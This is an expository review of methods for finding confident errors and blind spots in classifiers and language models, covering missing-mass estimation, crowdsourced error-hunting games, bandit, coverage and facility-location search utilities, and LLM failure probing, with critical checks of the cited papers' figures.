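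*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) replaces the joker with a label called "Everything Else" for language models. A language model can produce an endless variety of answers, so nobody can try them all. The method samples several answers to the same question and estimates their missing mass. If eight of ten answers agree and the other two differ from each other, there are two singletons and the estimate is 20 per cent. The method keeps sampling as long as one more answer is likely to reduce the missing mass noticeably, and then determines whether the prediction set needs "Everything Else".

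On three open-ended tasks with two language models, this method gave fewer uninformative sets than earlier methods while maintaining the guaranteed success rate. Some uninformative sets are unavoidable. If the right answer appears among the model's attempts for only 70 per cent of questions, a method with a 90 per cent guarantee must include "Everything Else" for at least 20 per cent of questions.

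The missing mass here describes the model's answers, not whether they are correct. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times produces no singletons, so the estimate is zero. The method allows for this by calibrating on questions with known answers, but that protects the user only on average over similar questions.

Both labels are working versions of the catch-all that Steele and Stefánsson doubt. They avoid part of the philosophical difficulty because nobody has to imagine the full set of possibilities, only to recognise afterwards that an answer wasn't on the list. But the guarantees depend on exchangeability, so they cover unseen answers from the same population but not changes in the population itself. Xie and colleagues leave such changes to future work.

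### From a rate to a decision

A planner with a suitable record can now estimate one of the two numbers that earlier had to be made up. Suppose policy B has run 1,000 times under steady conditions, and 10 of those runs each ended in an outcome seen in no other run. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next run ends in a new kind of outcome is then 10/1,000, or 0.01. This would support setting aside 0.01, as one planner did, over the other planner's 0.001, although the margin of error is wide with so few runs.

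The return of −100 is harder to estimate. One of Chung and colleagues' corrections would use the average value of the singletons, assuming that unseen things resemble things seen once. But that correction gave a large overestimate for technology companies, and none of their methods handled simulations where rare records could have large values, which are the cases that worry safety engineers.

The choice between the two policies depends heavily on this second number. With a probability of 0.01 and an adversary's budget of 10, B's worst-case mean is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1u, where u is the return from the unforeseen outcome. A's is 0, so B is better only if u is above −54. The planner can estimate the 0.01 by counting singletons, but needs some idea of what the unforeseen outcome might be to judge whether u is above −54.

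## Experiments in which people look for confident errors

A planner who counts singletons can estimate how often surprises will occur, but not what they will be. To find actual examples, several research groups have asked people to look for confident errors. Attenberg and colleagues started this approach with the hate-speech classifier.

### Why random checks fail

Suppose that 0.1 per cent of web pages contain hate speech, and that the classifier is right 95 per cent of the time on both hateful and harmless pages. A random sample of 20,000 pages then contains about 20 hateful ones, and the classifier passes one of these as harmless. An inspector has to read about 20,000 pages to find that one, and will also come across about 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier wrongly flagged. Reading only the pages that the classifier passed hardly helps, because there are still about 19,000 of them.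 (The paper gives the classifier a "95% error rate", but its other figures work only if 95 per cent is the accuracy.)

*Active learning*, in which people label the inputs that the model is least certain about, takes less effort but skips confident errors.

### Beat the Machine

Attenberg and colleagues instead invited people to attack the classifier, much as companies hire "white hat" hackers to break into their systems. Workers on Mechanical Turk submitted the addresses of web pages that they thought the classifier would get wrong. They earned 1 cent for every five addresses and up to 50 cents for each page that fooled the classifier. Separate, trusted judges decided what each page contained.

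In the first version of the game, workers couldn't tell whether they were playing well because the judges took anything from a few minutes to a few hours. The researchers then showed workers the classifier's classification immediately and gave them a provisional bonus, which turned into cash once the judges agreed. But the researchers mainly wanted hateful pages that the classifier had missed, and workers found it much easier to collect harmless pages that it had flagged. Some workers also cheated by submitting random pages and claiming every time that the classifier was wrong.

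To fix this, the researchers split the game into two tasks, one for hateful pages that the classifier passed and one for harmless pages that it flagged. If a worker looking for missed hate speech submitted a page that the classifier confidently labelled hateful, the system could reject it at once. This version also introduced the sliding scale of payment, which paid the full 50 cents only for the most confident mistakes. Workers also earned a little for pages that the classifier labelled correctly but with low confidence, such as a hateful page to which it gave a 60 per cent chance of being hateful.

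The researchers tried the final version on two classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content. They compared it with a standard check called *stratified sampling*, which divides the range of confidence scores into equal bands and draws the same number of pages from each. Stratified sampling finds more errors than random sampling because it includes more uncertain pages.

| Classifier | Errors among pages from stratified sampling | Errors among pages that workers submitted |
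|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | more than 25% |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

The errors the workers found were also more serious. In a quarter of them, the classifier had labelled an objectionable page harmless with 100 per cent confidence, whereas most of the errors found by stratified sampling were near misses.

The comparison of rates probably makes the workers look more successful than they were. They could see the classifier's output before submitting a page, so the 27 per cent excludes pages they tried and dropped. Cost per error found would be a fairer measure. The difference in severity is more convincing, because sampling more of the uncertain pages would raise the inspectors' success rate but find even fewer confident errors.

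#### Oddities or patterns?

A designer can do more about systematic errors than about unrelated ones. To see which kind the workers had found, Attenberg and colleagues trained a new model on the workers' pages alone, to tell the missed objectionable pages from the false alarms. The new model did well on pages held back from its training, whereas it would have done badly if the errors had nothing in common. A model trained in the same way on pages from stratified sampling did less well, and each model was poor at classifying the other's pages. The workers had therefore found systematic errors in areas that stratified sampling had mostly missed.

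However, a worker who discovers one trick can submit many similar pages, and a model would learn those easily too. So the test shows that the errors come in groups, but not how common such pages are on the web.

Attenberg and colleagues were also cautious about adding the errors to the classifier's training data. Giving extra weight to extreme cases can ruin some models, such as a straight line fitted to data with a few outliers. Other methods, however, improve a lot when training concentrates on past mistakes.

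Anyone can recognise most hateful pages, but only an expert can recognise some errors. When the NYU Center for Data Science interviewed Panos Ipeirotis, one of the researchers, about the 2015 version of the paper, he was building a system to detect misconduct in financial institutions. Its training data contained past cases, so his team asked independent financial analysts to think of kinds of misconduct that nobody had yet caught. This covers more than labelling existing data does, but it is limited to what the analysts can imagine.

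### Contradicting the model's rules

Players of Beat the Machine had to guess what would fool the classifier. Vandenhof and Law (2019), in *Contradict the Machine*, gave workers a hint. Their program first finds short rules that roughly describe when a model is confident. For film reviews, a rule might be that a review containing "best" but not "bad" is positive.

A worker then sees a review that fits the rule and that the model has confidently classified as positive. If the review is actually negative, the worker has found a confident error and reports it. Otherwise, the worker tries to rewrite it as a negative review that still fits the rule. For example, if the rule requires "best" and excludes "bad", the worker could write "The best part of this film is the end". A worker who can't think of a change can reject the task. The program uses the results to choose which rule to show next.

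Vandenhof and Law tested the method on film reviews, food reviews and text messages. The model they attacked based its predictions only on which words a text contained. They removed a cluster of similar examples from its training data to make sure there were errors to find. They scored each method by the number of confident errors it found, minus the cost of the workers' time. Their method scored 67.5 per cent higher than an earlier search algorithm on film reviews, 32.1 per cent higher on food reviews and 68.5 per cent higher on text messages.

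Part of this gain comes from the workers being able to write new texts, while the algorithm could only pick them from an existing collection. A text written to break a rule may be unlike anything the model would receive in use. The rules themselves clearly helped on two of the three datasets, but made little difference for film reviews, where they described the model poorly.

### Searching through photographs

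People can easily rewrite a sentence, but few can produce a new photograph to a specification, so researchers working on images have asked people to describe or check existing ones.

In *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, Han, Dong and Demartini (2021) trained a classifier on birds, zebras and trains, then tested it on photographs that also included aeroplanes, giraffes and clocks. The classifier had no labels for these, so they were unmodelled unknowns, and many also became confident errors. It classified one aeroplane as a bird with a confidence of 0.999.

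For each photograph, the method lists the others that are most similar according to the classifier's features, and those that are most similar according to people's written descriptions. If the lists differ a lot and the classifier is confident, the method treats the photograph as likely to be misclassified. It adds the 100 most suspicious photographs to the training data with labels taken from the descriptions, retrains the classifier and repeats the process.

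The classifier's accuracy rose from 46 per cent to 82 per cent by the tenth round. When the researchers added only photographs from the three missing classes, which requires knowing what is missing, it reached 83 per cent by the fifth round. Its confidence in its remaining wrong answers about the new classes also fell sharply within a few rounds, so ordinary checks of low-confidence answers can then catch them.

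The search's contribution is less clear. In the first round, 55 of the 100 photographs it picked belonged to the missing classes. Two earlier algorithms found fewer, but these classes made up about 51 per cent of the test photographs, so random picking would have done nearly as well. The method also needs people to describe every test photograph. Han and colleagues simulated this step with existing captions, written by five people for each photograph. A designer who had these captions could find most of the errors without the search, by comparing the captions with the classifier's labels.

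#### When people disagree about the right answer

In 2021, Google Research ran a public challenge to find mistakes in Open Images, a collection of about nine million photographs with mostly machine-generated labels. Participants submitted photographs paired with labels and scored points when human raters disagreed with the average prediction of several models.

*Is a picture of a bird a bird?* (Parrish, Hao and colleagues, 2024) analyses the results. The ten participants submitted 10,668 different valid pairs, using 23 labels such as "bird", "muffin" and "nurse". At least 19 people rated each pair, and the researchers accepted an answer if about two-thirds of them agreed. Raters did not reach that level of agreement on 38.5 per cent of the pairs. Some were hard cases, such as whether a person in a white coat is a physician, but people also disagreed about whether "bird" applied to a painting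 of a bird, a team mascot or a roast chicken.

The answers also depended on which question raters were asked. Some judged whether the photograph showed what the label named, and others judged whether a machine's answer about the label was right. The two groups' answers ("yes", "no" or "ambiguous") differed for 35.8 per cent of the photograph-label pairs that both rated. In most of these cases, one of the two answers was "ambiguous".

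Counting confident errors requires an undisputed true label for each case. In Google's challenge, more than a third of the pairs had no such label, perhaps because people who look for difficult cases tend to find ones that are difficult for everyone.

At least one of six image classifiers got 73 per cent of the 6,564 pairs on which the raters agreed wrong, and all six got 710 wrong. Raters attributed more than half of those 710 errors to visual similarity, such as a bat that looks like a bird. The 710 include every pair on which all six classifiers disagreed with the raters, however confident the classifiers were, so some may not be confident errors.

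#### What a model should know

In *What Should You Know?*, Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2022) asked people to explain errors as well as find them. Their classifiers identified rooms from photographs. In one task, workers listed the objects needed to recognise the room, such as an oven and a sink for a kitchen. In another, they named the objects highlighted on a map of the pixels that had most influenced the classifier. If the classifier labelled a kitchen as a conference room, comparing the two lists might show that it had relied on a chair and the ceiling rather than the oven. The method then flags similar photographs on which the classifier is confident, without anyone having to check them.

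To test the method, the researchers built blind spots into the classifiers. For example, they left out training photographs of kitchens with ovens. They also left out photographs of beds outside bedrooms, so a classifier might call any room with a bed a bedroom. They measured *precision*, the share of flagged photographs that were confident errors, and *recall*, the share of all confident errors that the method flagged.

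In one test, on errors like the bed, the new method had a precision of 86 per cent and a recall of 52 per cent, compared with 63 and 38 per cent for an earlier search algorithm. Choosing the photographs classified with the lowest confidence, as active learning does, gave a recall of only 17 per cent, slightly worse than random choice at 19 per cent. This supports Attenberg and colleagues' view that looking for uncertainty is a poor way to find confident errors.

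Overall, the new method scored 31 per cent higher than the earlier algorithm on a measure that combines precision and recall. Most of the gain from human help came from people naming what the classifier had used. Adding their list of what it should have used improved precision and recall by only about 5 per cent each.

### How much remains unfound

Sharifi Noorian and colleagues could calculate recall only because every photograph in their test sets already had a correct label. With 300 photographs annotated by workers, their method found just over 60 per cent of the confident errors in one collection and 42 per cent in another. It found all 98 errors from a blind spot involving living rooms with sofas, but only 5 per cent of the 207 errors from one involving conference rooms with a woman at the table. A designer without the labels would have seen a list of errors in both cases, and could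 not have told from the lists that the second was missing most of the errors.

The success rates from Beat the Machine don't show how many kinds of blind spot a classifier has. If 27 per cent of submissions are errors, there might be 30 kinds or 3,000, because workers need only a few good ideas to keep earning bonuses. Nor can the success rates be converted into an error rate for the whole system, since nobody knows how likely a worker was to think of a particular page. Stratified sampling does allow that estimate, because the designer knows how likely each page was to enter the sample and can work back from the errors in each band.

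Counting singletons doesn't solve this problem either. Suppose workers find 200 errors, which a designer sorts into kinds, and 20 kinds appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the workers' next find will be of a new kind is then 20 ÷ 200, or 10 per cent, if they keep searching in the same way. The chance that the system's users will meet a new kind of error could be much higher or lower. If the workers stop finding new kinds, the classifier may have no more blind spots, or the workers may have run out of ideas.

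### Repairing a blind spot

Designers can correct the labels of the errors they find and add them to the training data, but this may do little to fix blind spots that nobody has found. Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2025) tried to fix those too in *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*. They took confident errors from two text classifiers and asked a "teacher", either a person or the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo, to work out what had gone wrong.

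Most of the errors came from slightly altered texts. One program replaced words with synonyms and another introduced misspellings, in ways meant to leave the right answer unchanged. A classifier might label "I'm honestly so sad" as negative but confidently label it as positive after "dejected" replaces "sad". The teacher compares the two versions and writes a hypothesis, for example that the classifier has trouble with less common words for sadness. The teacher then suggests a different weakness the classifier may have and writes new labelled examples for both hypotheses. The researchers retrain the classifier with these examples, which amounted to only 2 per cent of the original training data.

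The classifiers were BERT, a small language model with 110 million parameters, and Llama 2 7B, which has 7 billion. Their three tasks were to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, whether a film review is positive, and whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The researchers counted the wrong answers given with a confidence of at least 0.65 on newly altered test texts, both before and after retraining.

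The paper's introduction says that confident errors fell by 15.78 per cent with examples from people and by 22.37 per cent with examples from GPT-3.5. Its results section gives 21.68 and 23.43 per cent. The difference probably comes from the averaging. Adding up all the errors in the paper's results gives falls of about 15.4 and 22.4 per cent, while averaging the percentages from the twelve separate tests gives exactly the second pair. These are the averages for each task:

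| Task | Examples from people | Examples from GPT-3.5 | Known errors relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 43.7% | 27.7% | 6.2% |
| Film reviews | 18.7% | 23.8% | 8.1% |
| Question and answer | 2.6% | 18.8% | 9.6% |

Both kinds of teacher usually beat relabelling, and accuracy on unaltered text stayed within about one percentage point. People did best on the task closest to everyday life and badly on questions and answers, where several misunderstood what to do. In one test on that task, their examples increased the number of confident errors by 5.5 per cent. But people also had insights that GPT-3.5 missed. One worker noticed that changing "June 15" to "John 15" turned a date into a Bible reference. The human examples cost $1,072 and GPT-3.5's cost $46, so a designer with a limited budget would probably choose the language model. The gap is probably wider now, since GPT-3.5 is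 several generations old.

The results are less informative about confident errors in ordinary use. On the task of comparing sentences, BERT made 952 confident errors on 1,725 test items after the synonym program had altered them. It was 82 per cent accurate on the unaltered items, so it can't have made more than about 304 errors of any kind on those. Most of the 952 errors therefore occurred only because the program had searched for words that would cause mistakes.

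The threshold of 0.65 is also low, since with two possible labels the confidence can't fall below 0.5. Even a calibrated model would be wrong 35 per cent of the time at 0.65.

Lippmann and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence about blind spots is indirect, because nobody knew where the classifiers' blind spots were. In a smaller experiment, they created known blind spots by removing film reviews containing certain positive or negative words from the training data of an older type of classifier. They then wrote exact descriptions of what was missing and had a language model produce matching examples. Confident errors fell by 74 to 81 per cent, but they also fell by 55 per cent in a classifier trained on all the reviews, which had no artificial blind spot to repair. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the extra training rather than from an accurate description of the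 blind spot.

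## Algorithms that search for confident errors

Players of Beat the Machine decided where to look for errors. An algorithm can make that choice instead, so that people only have to check the answers it selects. Lakkaraju and colleagues published the first such algorithm. Two later papers each argued that the existing searches had the wrong goal, and proposed a new measure of success and a new search to go with it. All three papers used versions of the same four datasets, so readers can see what each change achieved.

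### Betting on groups

The person searching for errors may not have built the classifier. A court, for example, may buy a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore treat the classifier as a *black box*. The searcher sees a label and a confidence for each input, but not the training data or the learned rule. The search covers only inputs that the classifier assigned to the critical class with confidence above a threshold τ, set at 0.65. The oracle can check only a limited number of these inputs, 20 per cent in the experiments.

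Checking an input x earns a utility of

u(x) = [1 if the label is wrong, 0 if it is right] − γ × cost(x).

The cost, between 0 and 1, represents the oracle's time, and γ sets its weight. With γ at 0.2 and a cost of 1 for every photograph, a wrong label was worth 0.8 and a right one −0.2. Longer text passages had a higher cost. The algorithm tries to maximize the total value.

This can only work if errors cluster and the features available to the searcher can describe the clusters. If errors cluster, a classifier that labels one white dog "cat" will probably do the same to the next white dog, so each error found shows where to look for more. But a searcher whose data recorded nose shape and not colour could not separate white dogs from black ones, so finding one error would not lead to the next. Lakkaraju and colleagues point out that without features that can describe the clusters, no algorithm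 can do better than blind search.

The algorithm first sorts the inputs into groups that a person can understand. A standard data-mining program proposes patterns, such as "contains 'slow' but not 'funny'", and the algorithm selects a set of them that covers every input. Each pattern has a penalty, which is lower when the pattern is short and its members resemble each other, in their features and in the classifier's confidence, and differ from the members of other groups. Finding the best set is computationally intractable, so the algorithm adds one pattern at a time, choosing the one that covers the most new inputs relative to its penalty.

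The algorithm then treats choosing among the groups as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, like that of a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. It checks one input from each group, then repeatedly draws from the group with the highest sum of its average utility so far and a bonus that is larger for groups it has tried less. The bonus gives a second chance to a group whose first input happened to have the right label.

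Unlike slot machines, groups run out. Each check removes an input, which changes the share of errors among the rest. Standard methods for changing payouts give old results less weight at a fixed rate, which somebody has to choose. Lakkaraju and colleagues instead multiply each old result by

inputs left in the group now ÷ inputs left just after that check.

If 80 photographs were left after an early check and 40 are left now, that check counts half. If nobody has drawn from the group since, it counts in full. (The paper's prose describes this ratio upside down, but its formula is the one above.)

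#### Did the errors cluster?

Two of the four datasets contain 10,000 sentences each. In one, the classifier has to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and in the other, subjective sentences from objective ones. The researchers removed some kinds of sentence from the training data to create blind spots. The third consists of Amazon reviews, with a classifier trained on electronics and tested on books. The fourth has 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs, and the half used for training contained only black dogs and non-black cats.

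To measure clustering, the researchers calculated the *entropy* of the errors across groups, which is high when the errors are spread evenly and zero when they are all in one group. The entropy was 32 to 37 per cent lower than when they shuffled the inputs at random among groups of the same sizes. If the shuffled entropy were 5 bits, equivalent to an even spread over 32 groups, a 35 per cent reduction would give 3.25 bits, equivalent to an even spread over about 10. The errors were therefore concentrated, but in more than one or two groups.

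The researchers created the blind spots in three of the datasets by removing similar examples, so clustering there is not surprising. The Amazon reviews are a better test because their blind spots came from an ordinary change of subject. Errors in the reviews were about as concentrated as in the other datasets.

The researchers scored the bandit by its *regret*, the amount by which its total utility fell short of that of a policy that always draws from the best group. It had the lowest regret of the bandit methods on three datasets. On the Amazon reviews, a standard method with a fixed discount rate did slightly better at one rate but worse at others. A searcher would not know in advance which rate to choose.

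The complete algorithm also beat random checks, checks of the least confident answers, and two methods that look for inputs unlike the training data, even though those two had access to the training data. On the photographs, it drew often from a group of white chihuahuas and a group of brown dogs, and less often from a group of white cats, which the classifier had seen in training. It kept drawing chihuahuas until there were none left.

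### Finds that are all alike

Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, object that the bandit receives the same reward for an eleventh misclassified chihuahua as for the first sign of a new blind spot, although a designer who has already seen ten learns little from another. More errors are likely to turn up near those already found, so equal rewards encourage the bandit to keep searching there. In their own test on cats and dogs, most of the first five errors found by the best bandit policy were tabby cats near what looked like a cage.

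They also object that the bandit gets the same reward for five errors from one corner of a blind spot as for five from different parts of it, which would show how far the blind spot extends. They make the same objection about how many users an error could affect, since the bandit gets as much reward for an oddity that users will almost never meet as for an error in a crowded region.

Their alternative rewards a search for how much of the data its finds "cover". Let c(x) be the classifier's confidence on input x, and let sim(x, q) be the similarity between x and a discovered error q. The utility is

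U = Σ c(x) × (the highest sim(x, q) for any discovered error q), summed over all inputs x.

The similarity is e^(−d/σ), where d is the distance between the inputs and σ sets how far one error's coverage reaches. It is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as d grows.

A new error adds to the total only for inputs that are closer to it than to any error found earlier. Its contribution can therefore shrink but never grow as more errors are found, a property known as *diminishing returns*. Finding the best possible set of errors is intractable. But for totals of this kind, a standard theorem guarantees that a *greedy* search, which picks the error that adds most to the total at each step, gets at least 63 per cent of the best total. This guarantee applies only if the locations of the errors are known in advance.

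A real search has to guess, so Bansal and Weld multiply the coverage that an input would add by the estimated probability that its label is wrong. The first estimate comes from the classifier's confidence. After each check, the algorithm revises the estimate for the whole group to

(λ × first estimate + errors found) ÷ (λ + checks made),

where λ sets how slowly the estimate changes. With λ = 4 and a first estimate of 0.25, a group with 4 errors in 6 checks gets (1 + 4) ÷ 10 = 0.5. This version has no guarantee, since it may pick an input whose label turns out to be right.

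| Dataset | Gain in coverage over the bandit | Share of the all-knowing greedy search's coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective sentences | 24% | 63% |
| Film reviews | 43% | 59% |
| Amazon reviews | 42% | 74% |
| Cats and dogs | 46% | 48% |

The gains over the bandit are less impressive than they look. Coverage is Bansal and Weld's own measure, and they acknowledge that the bandit was not designed to maximise it. They also ran the bandit on groups from a standard clustering method, not on the describable groups that Lakkaraju and colleagues had found to concentrate errors better. The table therefore shows that a search designed for coverage achieves more of it, but not that designers should want coverage. More persuasively, on all four datasets the new search also beat the simple strategy of checking the least confident answers, which the bandit failed to do on all four.

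### Errors that the confidence already predicts

A calibrated classifier errs at a rate of 1 − c on predictions made with confidence c, so 1,000 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 will include about 200 errors. With the confidence threshold τ at 0.65, all 200 count as confident errors, even though the confidence scores already led users to expect them. Karsten Maurer and Walter Bennette make this criticism in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018), arguing that such errors show only that the model is performing as it should.

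An algorithm that counts errors can also get a good score without learning anything about the classifier. If it checks only predictions with a confidence of 0.66, just above the threshold, about a third will be wrong even if the classifier has no blind spots.

Maurer and Bennette therefore compare the errors found with the number that the confidence scores predict. Their *standardised discovery ratio* is

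errors found ÷ Σ(1 − c), summed over all the inputs checked.

The ratio is adapted from a statistic that compares deaths in a group of patients with the number expected from the patients' initial risk. A ratio of 1 means the search found as many errors as the classifier's confidence implied, and a ratio of 2 means it found twice as many.

Their criticism needs one qualification, because a calibrated classifier can still have a blind spot. If it labels 100 white dogs "cat", as in the earlier example, those dogs account for half of its 200 errors, and finding them reveals a great deal. The ratio of actual to predicted errors can detect this blind spot if the search finds the right place. A random sample has an expected ratio of 1, but checking the 100 white dogs would find 100 errors where the confidence predicted 20, a ratio of 5.

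To look for such places, Maurer and Bennette reward each discovered error by

log(1 ÷ (1 − c)).

If a classifier is calibrated, a searcher has to check an average of 1 ÷ (1 − c) predictions at confidence c to find one error. That is 5 predictions at 0.8 and 100 at 0.99. The logarithm reduces the rewards to 1.61 and 4.61, so that the search doesn't spend its whole budget on extremely rare errors. The full utility is

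A search for confident errors can be scored by summing log(1 ÷ (1 − c(q))) over the errors q it found, where c(q) is the model's confidence in its prediction for q, and then subtracting the average distance from an input to the nearest error found. The score, W, is higher when the model was more confident in its errors and when inputs are closer to an error that was found.

The second part encourages variety. It comes from the *facility location* problem, in which a company wants good sites for its warehouses but also wants every customer to be close to a warehouse.

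The algorithm also estimates the probability of error differently from the earlier searches, which keep a separate tally for each group. It fits a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to all the inputs checked so far, using each input's features and the classifier's confidence to predict errors. Until the oracle has seen at least one right and one wrong label, the algorithm uses 1 − c as its estimate.

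Maurer and Bennette drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 inputs from each of the four datasets and allowed each search 100 checks. On the two sets of sentences, the classifiers were most overconfident just above the threshold, and all the searches had similar ratios. On the Amazon reviews and the photographs, where overconfidence was greatest at higher confidence levels, the new search usually did best. Its median ratio on the photographs was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of both the bandit and the strategy of checking the least confident answers. The improvement over the coverage search is modest, and the new search was designed to raise this ratio, just as the coverage search was designed to raise coverage.

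### The same finds under three utilities

A small example shows how much the choice of utility matters. Suppose a classifier has labelled ten photographs "cat". Its confidence is 0.7 for four photographs of white animals and three of grey animals, and 0.99 for three of animals on a pale sofa. Let the distance between photographs be 0 within each of these three groups and 2 between groups, and let σ be 1, so the similarity between groups is e⁻² = 0.135.

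Three searchers each check three photographs:

- Ann checks three white animals, and all three are dogs.
- Ben checks two white animals and a grey one. One of the white animals and the grey one are dogs.
- Cat checks the three animals on the sofa, and one is a dog.

| | Ann | Ben | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Lakkaraju and colleagues' utility | **2.4** | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Bansal and Weld's coverage | 3.5 | **5.3** | 3.6 |
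| Maurer and Bennette's utility | 2.4 | 1.8 | **3.2** |
| Discovery ratio | 3.3 | 2.2 | **33** |

For example, Ben's two errors fully cover the seven white and grey animals, which add 7 × 0.7 = 4.9 to his coverage, and barely cover the three on the sofa, which add 3 × 0.99 × 0.135 = 0.4. Under Maurer and Bennette's utility, his errors score 2 × 1.20 = 2.4, minus 0.6 because three of the ten photographs are at a distance of 2 from the nearest error he found.

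The winner differs by utility, and each suits a different purpose. An engineer collecting examples for retraining might prefer Ann's list. Someone who wants to know where the classifier fails would learn more from Ben's. Cat's single find matters most to a user who never checks answers with confidence above 0.95.

But the discovery ratio exaggerates Cat's success. If the classifier were calibrated and its errors independent, she would have had about a 3 per cent chance of finding at least one error in three checks at 0.99. Ann would have had almost the same chance of finding three errors in three checks at 0.7. Their results are about equally surprising, but Cat's ratio is ten times as high because she was expected to find so few errors. A high ratio based on only one or two errors is therefore weak evidence of a blind spot.

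### Checking the least confident answers

Before presenting their own algorithm, Maurer and Bennette reran the coverage search on the data files that Bansal and Weld had released. On all four datasets, checking the least confident answers gave more coverage than the search designed to maximise it. Bansal and Weld had found the opposite on all four.

| | Bansal and Weld | Maurer and Bennette |
|---|---|---|
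| Inputs | Test sets of up to 5,000 | 1,000 samples of 1,000 from the same files |
| Checks shown for the photographs | 50 | 100 |
| Image classifier | Two convolution layers, three linear | Eight convolution layers, two linear |
| Higher coverage | Coverage search | Least confident answers |

Maurer and Bennette attribute this result to the coverage formula, which weights each input by the classifier's confidence on that input rather than on the discovered error nearby. An error with confidence 0.66 that lies among inputs at 0.99 raises coverage nearly as much as an error at 0.99 in the same spot, and errors at 0.66 are much easier to find. They examined the inputs checked and confirmed that the simple strategy had found more errors.

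The explanation is plausible, but it applies equally to Bansal and Weld's experiment, so it can't account for the reversal. The number of checks may explain it. Maurer and Bennette checked a tenth of each sample, probably a much larger share than Bansal and Weld did. With that many checks, a strategy that finds many errors will cover most regions even if it isn't designed to. The repeated samples make the later result more reliable for small datasets, but neither paper varied the number of checks and the sample size to find where one strategy starts to outperform the other.

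*Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, a follow-up by Bennette, Maurer and Sean Sisti, falls between the two. With 50 checks on samples of 2,000 photographs, the coverage search and the simple strategy both achieved high coverage. The coverage search mostly checked answers of fairly low confidence, so it worked much like the simple strategy.

The follow-up also tested the central criticism more strictly, by first rescaling the confidence scores of three image classifiers to bring them closer to calibration. On images of cats and dogs, and on shoe photographs, the bandit and the coverage search then had ratios close to 1, meaning that they found about as many errors as the confidence scores predicted. Random checks did equally well by this measure. The third classifier was trained on colour photographs of faces and tested on greyscale ones. It was badly overconfident,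 and every search, including random checks, found nearly twice as many errors as expected.

The same experiment gives limited evidence about near-duplicates. The researchers measured how well the checked photographs were spread over the whole collection, and all the searches did about equally well. But they compared photographs by their pixels and counted every photograph checked, not just the errors, so a bandit could do well on this measure and still report errors that look alike to a person.

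#### How easily an answer changes

The follow-up introduced a search that can choose which photographs to check before it has found any errors. For each photograph, a program looks for the smallest change to the pixels that makes the classifier change its label. The researchers plot the size of this change against the classifier's confidence and fit a curve through the points. A photograph far below the curve needed a much smaller change than usual for its confidence level, which suggests that the classifier based its label on fragile features. The oracle checks those photographs first.

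On images of cats and dogs, this search found four times as many errors as expected in its first 20 checks, and more than twice as many after 50. The first six errors were mostly dogs with light fur or on light backgrounds. The training data contained no black cats, so the classifier had apparently learned to treat light colours as a sign of a cat. Lakkaraju and colleagues had imagined a similar error with a white dog.

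Bennette, Dufek and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors*, extended the method to numerical data and compared it with all the earlier searches. On the subjective and objective sentences, they looked for objective sentences labelled "subjective", where the classifier was hardly overconfident. The new search found about as many errors as expected (a ratio of about 1), and every other search found fewer. On speech sounds, the new search quickly reached a ratio of about 2. The facility location search reached that ratio only after finding enough errors to learn their pattern. The researchers suggest using the new method to find the first few errors and then switching to a search that learns from them.

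These results support Maurer and Bennette's criticism fairly well. When a classifier's confidence is accurate, the older searches find about as many errors as that confidence predicts, or fewer. However, one group of researchers ran all the tests that use the discovery ratio, and the tests used small classifiers in conditions chosen to produce errors, such as biased training data, overfitting or a mismatch between training and test data.

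### Searching language models

Recent methods of searching for errors in large language models keep the bandit's basic idea but mostly ignore confidence, counting any wrong answer as a failure even if the model expressed doubt. Without confidence scores, researchers can't calculate how many errors to expect, so they can't calculate the discovery ratio either. They still face the questions of whether errors cluster and how to reward finding a varied set of them.

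*Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding et al., 2025) describes a search through 28.8 million Wikipedia paragraphs for facts that models get wrong. The search starts with 40 randomly chosen paragraphs, and a language model writes multiple-choice questions about each. If the model under test gets more than half of a paragraph's questions wrong, the search tests paragraphs on similar subjects next. It drops a starting paragraph if the paragraphs it led to turn out to be easy.

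In tests on eight models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, this search had an average error rate of 38 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for an earlier method. When the researchers replaced the similar paragraphs with random ones, the error rate barely rose from step to step. So factual errors do cluster by subject, at least in these models, which are now old. (The paper also reports 40.7 times as many errors as another method, but that figure compares difficult paragraphs with failed tasks, which are different things to count.)

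#### Rewarding variety

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, address Bansal and Weld's complaint more directly. They want a search to maximise

Σ min(n, m), summed over all the kinds of failure found,

where n is the number of failures of one kind and m is a cap. With m = 5, fifty failures of the same kind earn 5, while five failures of each of three kinds earn 15. A designer gets enough examples to understand each kind, and the search has no reason to collect more.

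The algorithm can't maximise this sum directly, because the kinds aren't known in advance. It alternates between questions on subjects unlike those already covered and small variations on earlier questions. To choose where to search next, it adds a bonus for less explored options to the failure rate so far, much as the 2016 bandit did. After the search, another program sorts the failures into clusters, and a language model describes what the failures in each cluster have in common.

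For DeepSeek-V3.2, existing benchmarks had produced about 121 clustered failures of 4 kinds, while the new search produced about 108 of 10 kinds. For Llama 3.1 8B, each source produced about 240 failures, which fell into 4 kinds for the benchmarks and 19 for the search. But many failures belonged to no cluster, ranging across five models from 32 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast to 51 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The search also creates some of its own clusters when it varies a question that a model got wrong. The assumption that errors cluster therefore seems to hold for some of these models' errors, perhaps fewer than the clusters suggest.

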